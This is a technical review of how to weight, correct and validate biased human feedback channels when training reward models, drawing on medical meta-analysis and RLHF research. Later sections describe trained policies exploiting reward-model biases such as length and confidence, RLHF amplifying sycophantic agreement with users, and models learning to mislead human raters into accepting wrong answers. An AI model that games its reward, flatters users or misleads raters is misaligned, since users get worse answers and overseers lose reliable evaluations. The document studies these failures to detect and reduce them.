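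Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, study how to split a budget between true labels and cheaper preferences between two AI predictions. They prove that without some true labels, the estimate does not approach the right value however much data the developer collects. Whether preferences are also worth buying depends on how much information they add for their price. The method uses a first batch of true labels to estimate the variance under each possible split, then chooses the split with the smallest variance.

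The researchers' test on real data estimated how hedging words relate to the politeness of online requests. People had scored the requests, but the researchers derived the preferences from those scores by checking which AI prediction was closer to the score. The theory also assumes that the true label fully determines the preference, so it allows for biased AI predictions but not biased raters. A developer who applied it to raters who prefer longer responses would buy too many preferences.

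Where the new ratings go also matters. *Designing Experiments Toward Shrinkage Estimation* (2022) plans a medical experiment to complement existing observational data. In the tax example, 20 more ratings lower the error by 0.013, but on a topic where the comparisons have no bias, they lower it by only 0.001 because the comparisons are already good enough.

*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) examines a rule that uses an AI judge's scores to decide which answers people should check. The rule sends more human labels to groups of answers where the scores predict more varied human verdicts. For a right-or-wrong verdict, a score of s implies a variance of s·(1 − s), which is 0.25 at s = 0.5 and 0.05 at s = 0.95. The study explains why this rule can help on one system and do harm on another. One danger is that the AI judge may be confidently wrong, in which case the rule sends few human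 labels to the answers that need them most.

### Shared, opposite and varying biases

Suppose both channels in the example overvalue detail by 0.3. Any weights that sum to one then give a combined estimate that is also 0.3 too high. The formula can reduce only the random error, so it returns the inverse-variance weights and an error of 0.098.

Opposite biases can cancel. Suppose the advisers' ratings are replaced with critiques that have the same variance, 0.05, but undervalue detail by 0.3. The off-diagonal entries of M become 0.3·(−0.3) = −0.09, and the formula gives comparisons a weight of 0.55 and critiques 0.45. The error is 0.014, lower than for the mixture with unbiased ratings. This result depends heavily on the sign of the second bias. If critiques actually overvalue detail by 0.3, the same weights produce an error of 0.103.

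When two channels have biases in the same direction but of different sizes, one of the weights can be negative. Suppose comparisons overvalue detail by 0.3, ratings overvalue it by 0.1, and both have a variance of 0.01. The weights are −0.17 for comparisons and 1.17 for ratings. The formula uses the comparisons mainly as a measure of the bias and subtracts part of it from the ratings. This only reduces the error from 0.020 for the ratings alone to 0.018, and the error would be 0.028 if the comparisons had no bias after all. It is probably safer to require weights of at least zero, which here means dropping the comparisons.

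Biases that vary by context are easy to miss. Suppose comparisons overvalue detail by 0.3 in emotional advice and undervalue it by 0.3 in programming. A validation sample with equal numbers of both would show an average bias of zero. The developer would then give comparisons a weight of 0.83 and calculate an error of 0.008, when the error in each context would be 0.071. Using a separate matrix M for each context avoids this if each has enough validation data. Horter and colleagues go further and set a weight for every comparison, but their weights depend on the probability of a bias, not its size or direction.

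### When the bias is uncertain

A developer who knew the bias exactly would subtract it and not need to reduce the channel's weight. Subtracting 0.3 from the comparisons in the example would bring the error down to 0.008. In practice the bias is uncertain. If it has a mean m and a covariance matrix B, then

E[bbᵀ] = mmᵀ + B

and this average takes the place of bbᵀ in M. Subtracting the mean removes mmᵀ, so the weights then depend on V + B. The table shows the result when the expected bias is 0.3 and the developer subtracts it.

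| Standard deviation of the remaining bias | Weight on comparisons | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.014 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.025 |
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.033 |

The developer has to estimate the bias from other data. Subtracting the gap between the comparisons and the ratings from the comparisons just gives the ratings again. But if the developer has the same two channels for ten topics, and the bias is the same in all of them, nine of the topics give an estimate of the bias with a standard error of about 0.08. Using this estimate to correct the comparisons on the tenth topic lowers the error there to 0.0125 without any new judgements.

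Medical researchers use the same approach when they combine studies of unequal quality. Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009), in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, reanalysed eight studies of anti-D injections, which aim to stop Rhesus-negative women from forming antibodies during pregnancy that could harm a later baby. Their method has four steps:

1. Define the target question, and describe an idealised version of each study without its flaws.
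2. List the internal biases, which separate the real study from the idealised one, and the external biases, which separate the idealised study from the target question.
3. Ask several assessors for a range for each bias that they think is twice as likely as not to contain the true value.
4. Subtract each study's average bias from its result, add the variance of the bias to its sampling variance, and weight the study by the inverse of the total. If the studies still disagree, the total also includes a term for that.

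Before the adjustment, the odds of forming antibodies were 0.28 times as high with the injections as without them (95% interval 0.17 to 0.46). After it, they were 0.25 times as high (0.11 to 0.56). The variance of the combined estimate almost tripled, as if the studies had observed about 36 cases instead of 91. The largest study lost the most weight, because methods that ignore bias give the most weight to precise estimates.

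In human feedback, a rater's liking for length is an internal bias, while a validation sample of school essays has an external bias if the developer wants to judge tax advice. The method would let a developer use a flawed channel without trusting it fully. However, its results depend on the opinions of the assessors, who in this case were the four researchers. Their calculation also leaves out any correlation between the biases of different studies. Some biases were probably shared, since five of the eight studies compared treated women with women from an earlier period. If two channels each have a bias with a standard deviation of 0.3 and a sampling variance of 0.01, their average has an expected squared error of 0.050 when the biases are independent and 0.095 when they are identical.

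Simpler versions assign each type of study a weight. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* describes a scheme by Spiegelhalter and Best that gives randomised trials a weight of 1, registry studies 0.5 and case series 0.2. These weights reflect how large a bias might be, but they cannot correct for its direction.

Past studies can replace some of the guesswork. According to *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta‐analysis*, an examination of 228 meta-analyses found that poor randomisation and lack of blinding exaggerated treatment effects by about 10% on average. An AI developer could build a similar record by keeping the results of every validation sample and noting how much each channel's bias varied between projects.

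### Triangulation

Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, describe a method for handling biases that are hard to measure. Researchers compare several approaches to one causal question, chosen so that their main biases come from unrelated sources and preferably push the results in opposite directions. If the approaches agree, bias is an unlikely explanation for the agreement. The method produces a qualitative judgement and no weights.

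Suppose a study compares the past habits of bowel cancer patients with those of healthy people. The patients may over-report a habit they have heard is dangerous, which exaggerates its effect. A second comparison, with patients who have other cancers, largely avoids this problem, but it understates the effect if the habit causes those cancers too. If both comparisons link the habit to bowel cancer, neither bias can easily explain the whole result. In reward learning, a developer might pair preference comparisons that favour detailed answers with critiques from people who may prefer short answers because they must read and correct every sentence.

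Different methods do not always have different biases. Lawlor and colleagues point out that analysing one dataset with several statistical techniques is not triangulation, because the same unmeasured factors distort every result. Training five reward learners on the same comparisons would not be triangulation either, for the same reason. Even separate studies can share a bias. For example, statins lower cholesterol through a biological pathway that some genetic variants also act on. If that pathway has another effect, researchers could mistake it for an effect of cholesterol in both statin trials and genetic studies of those variants.

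The approaches must also address the same question. In an example about blood pressure and heart disease, the genetic studies found the largest benefit from lower pressure and the drug trials the smallest, although the known biases should have exaggerated the benefit in the trials. This is probably because the genetic studies reflected about 55 years of lower pressure and the trials about five. Similarly, a rating given after one reading might differ from one given after the user has acted on the advice, even if neither is biased, because they measure different things.

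Lawlor and colleagues also recommend negative controls, which test for an effect that should not exist. For feedback, a developer could pad an answer with sentences that add nothing and compare how people judge the two versions. Any preference for the padded version measures part of the length bias without requiring an expert's judgement, though the developer has to be sure the padding is worthless.

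*A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* stresses that researchers should choose their approaches in advance so that they complement one another. A developer who followed this advice would choose the next feedback channel because its errors differ from those of the existing channels, even if it was noisier.

### Shrinking towards the biased estimate

Often the developer has an unbiased estimate, a precise but possibly biased one, and no other information about the bias. Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators*, examine this case for medical trials and observational studies. With unrelated errors, the best weight on the biased estimate is

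λ = (variance of unbiased) / (bias² + variance of unbiased + variance of biased)

which gives 0.05/(0.09 + 0.05 + 0.01) = 0.33 in the example, as before. Their estimator replaces the unknown bias² with the squared gap between the two estimates. This makes the combination cautious when the estimates disagree, but the gap is a poor measure of bias because it contains the random errors of both. In the example its standard deviation is 0.24, almost as large as the bias itself.

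The next table compares this estimator with the other methods as the bias of the comparisons grows, assuming normally distributed errors. The ratings alone always have an error of 0.050.

| Bias of comparisons | Inverse-variance weights | Best weights, if bias² were known | Weights from the observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.028 |
| 0.3 | 0.071 | 0.033 | 0.046 |
| 0.6 | 0.258 | 0.044 | 0.060 |
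| 1.0 | 0.703 | 0.048 | 0.057 |

At a bias of 0.3, estimating the weight from the gap loses most of the benefit. At 0.6 the developer would do better to ignore the comparisons. No method can avoid this entirely, because for a single quantity no combination beats the unbiased estimate at every possible bias. But when the two errors are unrelated and have known variances, the estimator from Oberst and colleagues never has more than 2.25 times the error of the unbiased estimate, whatever the bias.

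In their simulations, the worst biases were typically three to five times the standard error of the unbiased estimate, which is large enough to do harm but hard to detect. Their estimator tolerated more bias than the four rival methods in every setting they tried, though one rival tolerated slightly more with a different tuning. They also simulated a real blood pressure trial of 9,361 patients alongside a biased observational study of 100,000. Combining the two helped until patients with kidney disease in the observational study had about 2.7 times the odds of receiving the intensive treatment. Beyond that, it did about as well as the trial alone.

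With three or more quantities to estimate, a stronger result is available. As *Data fusion for efficiency gain in ATE estimation* (2024) explains, Green and Strawderman (1991) extended a famous finding by the statistician Charles Stein to pairs of unbiased and possibly biased estimates. Suppose the developer estimates the value of detail on K topics, and the ratings have the same variance σ² on each. Every rating-based estimate moves towards the matching comparison-based estimate by the fraction

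(K − 2)·σ² / (sum of the squared gaps)

For ten topics on which the comparisons have a bias of 0.3 in either direction, the squared gaps add up to about 1.5 and the fraction is about 8·0.05/1.5 = 0.27. The average error falls from 0.050 to about 0.038. If the errors are normal, the total error over all topics is guaranteed to be lower than with ratings alone, whatever the biases are, but the error on a single topic can rise. A developer could therefore get better estimates for recipes but worse ones for medical advice, and might prefer to leave medical advice out of the pool.

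*Combining Observational and Experimental Datasets Using Shrinkage Estimators* (2020) later refined the fraction. In its simulations, the new estimators beat the experimental data alone in every condition tested, and one of them usually beat Green and Strawderman's when the two datasets covered similar people. A further version, double shrinkage, first averages the two estimates and then moves the result towards zero. According to *Data fusion for efficiency gain in ATE estimation*, its performance depends on how researchers divide people into groups, for reasons that remain unclear. How researchers divide feedback into topics could matter in the same way.

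### Tests on reward learning

The evidence for these weights comes from algebra, medical examples and simulations. Nobody appears to have published a test of a reward model trained on several human feedback channels weighted using V + bbᵀ. The closest experiments combine trusted labels with biased AI labels, but they correct the bias instead of giving the AI labels less weight.

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, adapt direct preference optimisation (DPO) to such data. They minimise

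(loss on AI labels) − [(loss on AI labels) − (loss on human labels)]

with the bracket computed only on pairs that have both kinds of label. This is the correction used in prediction-powered estimation, applied to a training loss. Further weights adjust for any difference between the models that wrote the two sets of answers. In the tests below, 20% of the pairs had a trusted label. The percentages are win rates against reference answers, with another AI model as the judge.

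| Task and source of the poor labels | Ordinary training on mixed labels | Corrected training | All labels trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 40% of labels flipped at random | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue, 40% of labels flipped at random | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, labels from a small AI judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

Only the last row tests anything like the biases of a real judge, and its trusted labels came from a larger AI model, not from people. The gain there was also smaller. More seriously, the experiments include no language model trained on the trusted 20% alone. In the tax example, ratings alone beat a naive mixture, and the trusted labels alone could do the same here. The results show that correcting the poor labels is better than mixing them in uncorrected, but not that using them is better than leaving them out.

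Xia and colleagues also tested a method that estimates preference probabilities directly, and a variant that gives the trusted labels extra weight. On summaries labelled by two AI models, the variant raised the win rate from 79.0% to 82.4%. Xia and colleagues set the extra weight to 1 for simplicity, so weights computed from the channels' errors might do better. *DeDPO* (2026) applies a similar correction to diffusion models, a type of image generator, and reports results at least as good as those from training on human labels alone.

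### Correct, down-weight, drop or validate

The calculations above suggest a procedure for each channel, but no experiment with human feedback has tested the whole procedure.

1. **Check for a shared bias.** If every channel could have the same bias, no weights will remove it. The developer needs a reference whose errors have a different source, such as a program that checks the tax calculations or experts who read neutral rewrites.
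2. **Correct a bias that is clear and stable.** Subtracting an estimated bias replaces the squared bias with the squared standard error of the estimate. Allowing for noise in the estimate itself, this helps when the estimated bias exceeds about 1.4 standard errors. The estimate must come from data other than the judgements it will correct, and the bias should be similar across topics and models.
3. **Down-weight for what remains.** The developer adds to the channel's variance the squared standard error of the correction and the variance of the bias between contexts. If the bias was too uncertain to subtract, its estimated square goes in as well. Biases that two channels may share belong in the off-diagonal entries of M.
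4. **Drop a channel that adds too little.** A negative weight is one reason to drop it. If the channels' errors are unrelated, a weight of 0.05 means that the channel removes only 5% of the error, and a modest mistake about its bias could outweigh that.
5. **Validate further when the answer would change the decision.** In the example, reducing the uncertainty about the bias from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers the error from 0.025 to 0.014. If the gap between an ordinary judgement and its reference has a standard deviation of 1, this takes about 100 validated items instead of 25. That is expensive for one topic, where the same expert judgements could estimate the answer directly. It is a better investment if the same correction applies to ten topics.

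## Testing the reward model after a policy has been trained on it

Every correction and weight is based on estimates from a validation sample of existing answers. Training a language model (the policy) on the corrected scores changes the answers it writes. Training favours answers that score highly, whether because they are good or because the reward model overrates them. A correction that held on the validation sample can therefore fail on the trained policy's answers.

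### Searching for high scores

The simplest search of this kind is best-of-N selection, in which the policy writes N answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose quality and length are independent across a policy's answers, both follow a standard normal distribution, and

score = quality + k·length

The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The score has a standard deviation of √(1 + k²), so the chosen answer has an average quality of 2.51/√(1 + k²) and an average length of 2.51·k/√(1 + k²). Without the length term, its average quality would be 2.51.

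| Answers to choose from | Extra length, k = 0.25 | Quality lost, k = 0.25 | Extra length, k = 1 | Quality lost, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 1.09 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 1.77 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 0.79 | 0.10 | 2.29 | 0.95 |

A developer might accept the small length bias, which makes the highest-scoring of 100 answers 0.61 standard deviations longer than average and lowers quality by 0.07. The large bias lowers quality by ten times as much. Both losses grow as more answers are searched.

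Errors that average to zero across ordinary answers can also inflate the scores of the answers a policy selects. Suppose the developer has removed the length bonus, and the score is now quality plus an unexplained error with a variance of 0.5. The highest-scoring of 100 answers then has an average quality of 2.05 and an average error of 1.02. A validation sample of ordinary answers would correctly show no average error, yet the scores of the chosen answers are too high by about one standard deviation of quality. Twenty accurate reference judgements of the chosen answers would be enough to detect this.

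### When a labelling bias changes behaviour

Raters sometimes favour answers that agree with the user. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this bias makes a trained policy more sycophantic. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and training that penalises the policy for moving away from the original model. If such training works perfectly,

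new probability of an answer ∝ old probability · e^(t·score)

where t is larger when the penalty is weaker. Let m₁ be the average of e^(t·score) among the original model's answers that agree with the user, and m₀ the average among those that correct the user. Then

new odds of agreeing = old odds · m₁/m₀

so agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. Suppose the original model agrees 30% of the time, every agreeing answer scores 0.5 and every correction scores 0. Training with t = 1 raises the rate of agreement to 41%, and t = 4 raises it to 76%. For a model that agreed only 1% of the time, the rates would be 1.6% and 6.9%.

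When t is small, the condition amounts to comparing the two groups' average scores. Stronger training gives more weight to the best-scoring answers in each group, which can reverse the effect. Suppose agreeing answers all score 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and 5% score 3. Agreeing answers have the higher average, 1 against 0.15, and agreement becomes more common at t = 1. At t = 2, the few corrections that score 3 get enough weight to make agreement rarer.

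The gap in average scores comes from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction. If raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the gap is positive when the average log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer in these pairs is positive. Agreeing answers can win most comparisons without meeting this condition. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, and the rest are so absurd that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers win 54% of these comparisons, but their average log-odds is −0.09, so weak training would make agreement slightly rarer.

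Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections, then scored them with three open reward models trained on human comparisons. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then had a different model answer the prompts and kept the highest-scoring of N answers. As N increased, agreement rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had the higher average score and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

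This is closer to real human feedback than most of the evidence on policy training, because the reward models learned from people's choices. But all three reward models were small, and the researchers used different instructions to produce the two groups of answers, one to support the user and the other to be accurate. So part of the gap may come from style, such as a more encouraging tone.

Shapira and colleagues also derive a penalty of ln(m₁/m₀)/t on agreeing answers, which would keep agreement at its original rate. In the 30% example, the penalty is 0.5, equal to the bonus. They did not train a policy with it. The penalty also requires an automatic detector of agreement, and the policy could learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

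### Removing one bias can strengthen another

A penalty on agreement corrects one nuisance feature and leaves the others in the score. To see why this can backfire, suppose that

score = quality + 0.5·length + 0.5·confidence

where all three are standard normal and quality is independent of the other two. Longer answers tend to sound less confident, because hedging takes words, so length and confidence have a correlation of −0.5. The best of 100 answers then has these averages:

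| Score used | Quality | Length | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both bonuses present | 2.24 | +0.56 | +0.56 |
| Length bonus removed | 2.24 | −0.56 | +1.12 |
| Both bonuses removed | 2.51 | 0 | 0 |

Removing only the length bonus doubles the excess confidence and does not improve quality. The bonus had been reducing confidence by favouring longer answers, which hedge more.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) name this problem and report an example from policy training. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on an existing reward model's scores, minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They did four training runs of 600 steps at each penalty.

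| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy, multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy, open trivia questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Initially right answers abandoned when challenged | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

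The penalty shortened the answers as intended, and a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have called it a success. But accuracy on open questions fell by 15 percentage points. Training without the penalty did not cause this drop, so the penalty was responsible. The 95% interval for the lowest accuracy is wide, from 29% to 52%, because there were only four runs. Sycophancy (last row) did not change significantly.

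Whether training exploited confidence instead of length is less certain. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, but 15 of those came from the fall in accuracy. The researchers cite earlier evidence that reward models favour confident answers, but did not test whether this one favoured them among the trained policy's answers. The penalty may have harmed accuracy in some other way. Such penalties remain in use. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, combines a linear length penalty with a reward model from the same family.

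Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested a published correction that fits a smooth curve to scores against length and subtracts it. Five reward models each chose the best of 64 answers to general instructions. The average absolute correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04 across all answers, but rose from 0.10 to 0.12 among answers to the same prompt. Best-of-N selection only compares answers to the same prompt, so the second correlation is the relevant one. Among those answers, three of the models switched from favouring longer answers to favouring shorter ones. On mathematics problems, the correction lowered the accuracy of one reward model's choices from 71.5% to 67.9%.

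Another published correction did better. It removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal representation. This weakened the same-prompt correlation for all five models on general instructions and improved the choices of four. A developer who uses regression calibration should likewise estimate the coefficient on length from differences between answers to the same prompt.

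No fixed test set can reliably detect these failures, even if it includes the true reward of every answer. Lamparth and colleagues prove this with an example in which features are normally distributed and training works perfectly. Removing a bonus of g per unit of length then changes the average of any other feature by

−t·g·(covariance of length with that feature)

where the covariance is the one among the original model's answers. If that model's longer answers tend to be worse, removing the bonus raises quality, and if they tend to be better, removing it lowers quality. The same correction, with identical test results, can therefore help one model and harm another. The researchers surveyed 30 published works on such corrections and found none with enough evidence to rule out a substitution. Twelve reported better results from the policy itself but did not report what happened to the other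 nuisance features.

Correcting a channel one feature at a time changes its weight. In the earlier calibration example, adding length to the equation raised the weight on ratings from 0.41 to 0.55. If ratings also favour a confident tone and nobody has measured it, the corrected scores now contain a third more of that bias, and about 18% more relative to quality. It is safer to put every measured nuisance feature in one equation and then track all of them in the trained policy's answers, though training may still exploit an unmeasured feature.

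### Reweighting old labels and collecting new ones

A developer can retrain the reward model as the policy changes. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, do this without new labels. Their method gives each old comparison the weight

(new probability of A · new probability of B) / (old probability of A · old probability of B)

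so that comparisons between answers the current policy is likely to write count for more. It then retrains the reward model with these weights and continues training the policy. This should help when the reward model is too simple to be accurate on every kind of answer, because the weights tell it where accuracy matters most.

On a summarisation task, a model with 1 billion parameters beat the reference summaries 63% of the time after ordinary training and 74% of the time after three stages of this method. A larger reward model both labelled the training data and judged the results. With GPT-4.1 nano as both labeller and judge, the win rate rose from 57% to 70%.

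Much of the gain probably came from penalising distance from the previous stage's policy, instead of the original model, at each new stage. In a comparison with one run per method, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full two-stage method reached 68.6%. The weights were also nearly equal, because exact weights vary enormously and Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power of 0.001 to reduce that variation. Even a pair a million times as likely under the new policy got at most 1.4% more weight.

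Even exact weights would not remove a labelling bias, because reweighting does not change the labels. Reweighting is also unreliable for answers that the original model almost never wrote, because few of the old comparisons include them.

The developer can deal with both problems by drawing a fresh validation sample at random from the trained policy's answers and refitting the error model, provided the reference standard doesn't share the raters' bias.

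Raters' error rates can also change as the policy is trained. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that human raters misjudged 42.9% of a model's answers to questions before RLHF and 58.5% afterwards. On programming tasks, their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. They became much more likely to accept wrong answers.

In the earlier win-rate example, raters recognised 90% of model A's real wins and 70% of its real losses, and its true win rate was 53%. Suppose training makes A's bad answers more persuasive, so that raters now recognise only 50% of its losses, but the true win rate stays the same. The recorded win rate rises to 71%. Correcting it with the old error rates gives 69%, which is 16 points too high, and the developer would mistake this error for an improvement.

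Nutrition researchers have a similar concern about trials that teach people to eat differently, because the lessons may also change how participants report their diet. Pittman, Stuart and Siddique (2020) note in *Characterizing Measurement Error in Dietary Sodium in Longitudinal Intervention Studies* that few studies had examined whether reporting error varies over time or between treatment groups, and they used urine measurements from two trials to investigate. *Effects of differential measurement error in self-reported diet* recommends a biomarker study within the trial, since an outside study helps only if its error model also applies to the trial.

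Sometimes a reward model remains accurate. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) checked its reward model against an answer key on all 25,600 answers that the policy produced during a 100-step training run. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy throughout, so the policy did not learn to inflate its score. This is encouraging, though the run was short and the task had checkable answers.

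Other developers collect new preferences and train a new reward model in every round. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies this approach with a large reward model in place of human raters. With human raters, each round would still need some reference judgements.

### Checks before and after training

A trial run takes less compute than full training. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward model for best-of-N selection or a short training run, with at least two different starting models. The developer then measures changes in quality, length, confidence and sycophancy, using a quality judge independent of the reward model. If quality falls, the developer can try subtracting only part of the correction. If a partial correction improves quality, the full correction was too large. If none does, the correction has probably removed something valuable.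 A successful trial is weak evidence about much longer training, which can expose rarer errors.

The developer can apply four further checks to answers from both the original model and the trial run.

The first check is to plot the residuals, meaning the reference judgements minus the reward model's scores, against each nuisance feature, using items that the developer did not use to fit the correction. If residuals fall as answers get longer, the reward model still over-rewards length. Grouping answers by length also reveals curved relationships that a single coefficient would miss. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) plots the scores themselves in a similar way and finds that several reward models favoured shorter solutions to mathematics problems. Residuals are better for this check because scores should rise with length if longer answers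 really are more useful. The check misses features that nobody recorded and biases that the reference judgements share.

Negative controls, pairs that differ only in a nuisance feature such as padding, can test the reward model as well as the raters. *DynaCF* (2026) rewrites the preferred answer in a pair to neutralise its formatting, wordiness or tone while keeping the content. It then measures how much that answer's lead over the other changes and whether the preference flips. This works only if the rewrite changes nothing but the intended feature. In one set of pairs meant to test politeness, *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) found that the more polite answers were also 29% longer and contained 37% more hedging words. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) also warns that editing one attribute can accidentally change others. Developers should therefore measure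 length, hedging and punctuation in the finished pairs. Even well-controlled pairs test only the features someone thought of, and they can miss a bias that appears only when several features occur together.

Leaving out one channel at a time shows how much a decision depends on each. Suppose detailed answers lead brief ones by 0.4 points in comparisons and 0.3 in ratings, but trail by 0.1 in critiques. With equal weights, the combined lead is 0.2. It stays positive without comparisons (0.1), ratings (0.15) or critiques (0.35), so the decision to favor detailed answers looks secure. But if comparisons and ratings both overvalue detail by 0.35, the true combined result is slightly negative, and omitting any single channel does not reveal this. The developer should also leave out groups of channels that might share a bias. Here, leaving out both comparisons and ratings reverses the decision.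 A large change does not prove that the omitted channel was biased, though, since it may have been the only one that reflected a real fault.

When an important bias remains unmeasured, a sensitivity analysis can show how large it would have to be to reverse the decision. *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* describes a version for random error, in which researchers assume a plausible range for the error variance and repeat the correction across it. For a shared systematic error, the calculation can be simple. Suppose the corrected scores put a new policy 0.20 points ahead of the old one, and its answers are 0.8 standard deviations more confident in tone. A shared bias toward confident answers of 0.20/0.8 = 0.25 points per standard deviation of tone would erase the lead. If the lead has a standard error of 0.08, a bias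 of about 0.05 points per standard deviation would make it statistically unclear.

The calculation does not show whether the bias exists, but ratings overvalued length by 0.6 in the calibration example, so a bias of 0.25 towards confidence is quite plausible. The developer should probably have experts judge neutral rewrites before choosing the new policy. If further training doubled the difference in tone without increasing the lead, a bias of 0.125 would be enough to erase it. If nobody has identified the nuisance feature, the developer can't calculate a threshold per unit and knows only that a total shared bias of 0.20 points in the new policy's favour would erase its lead.
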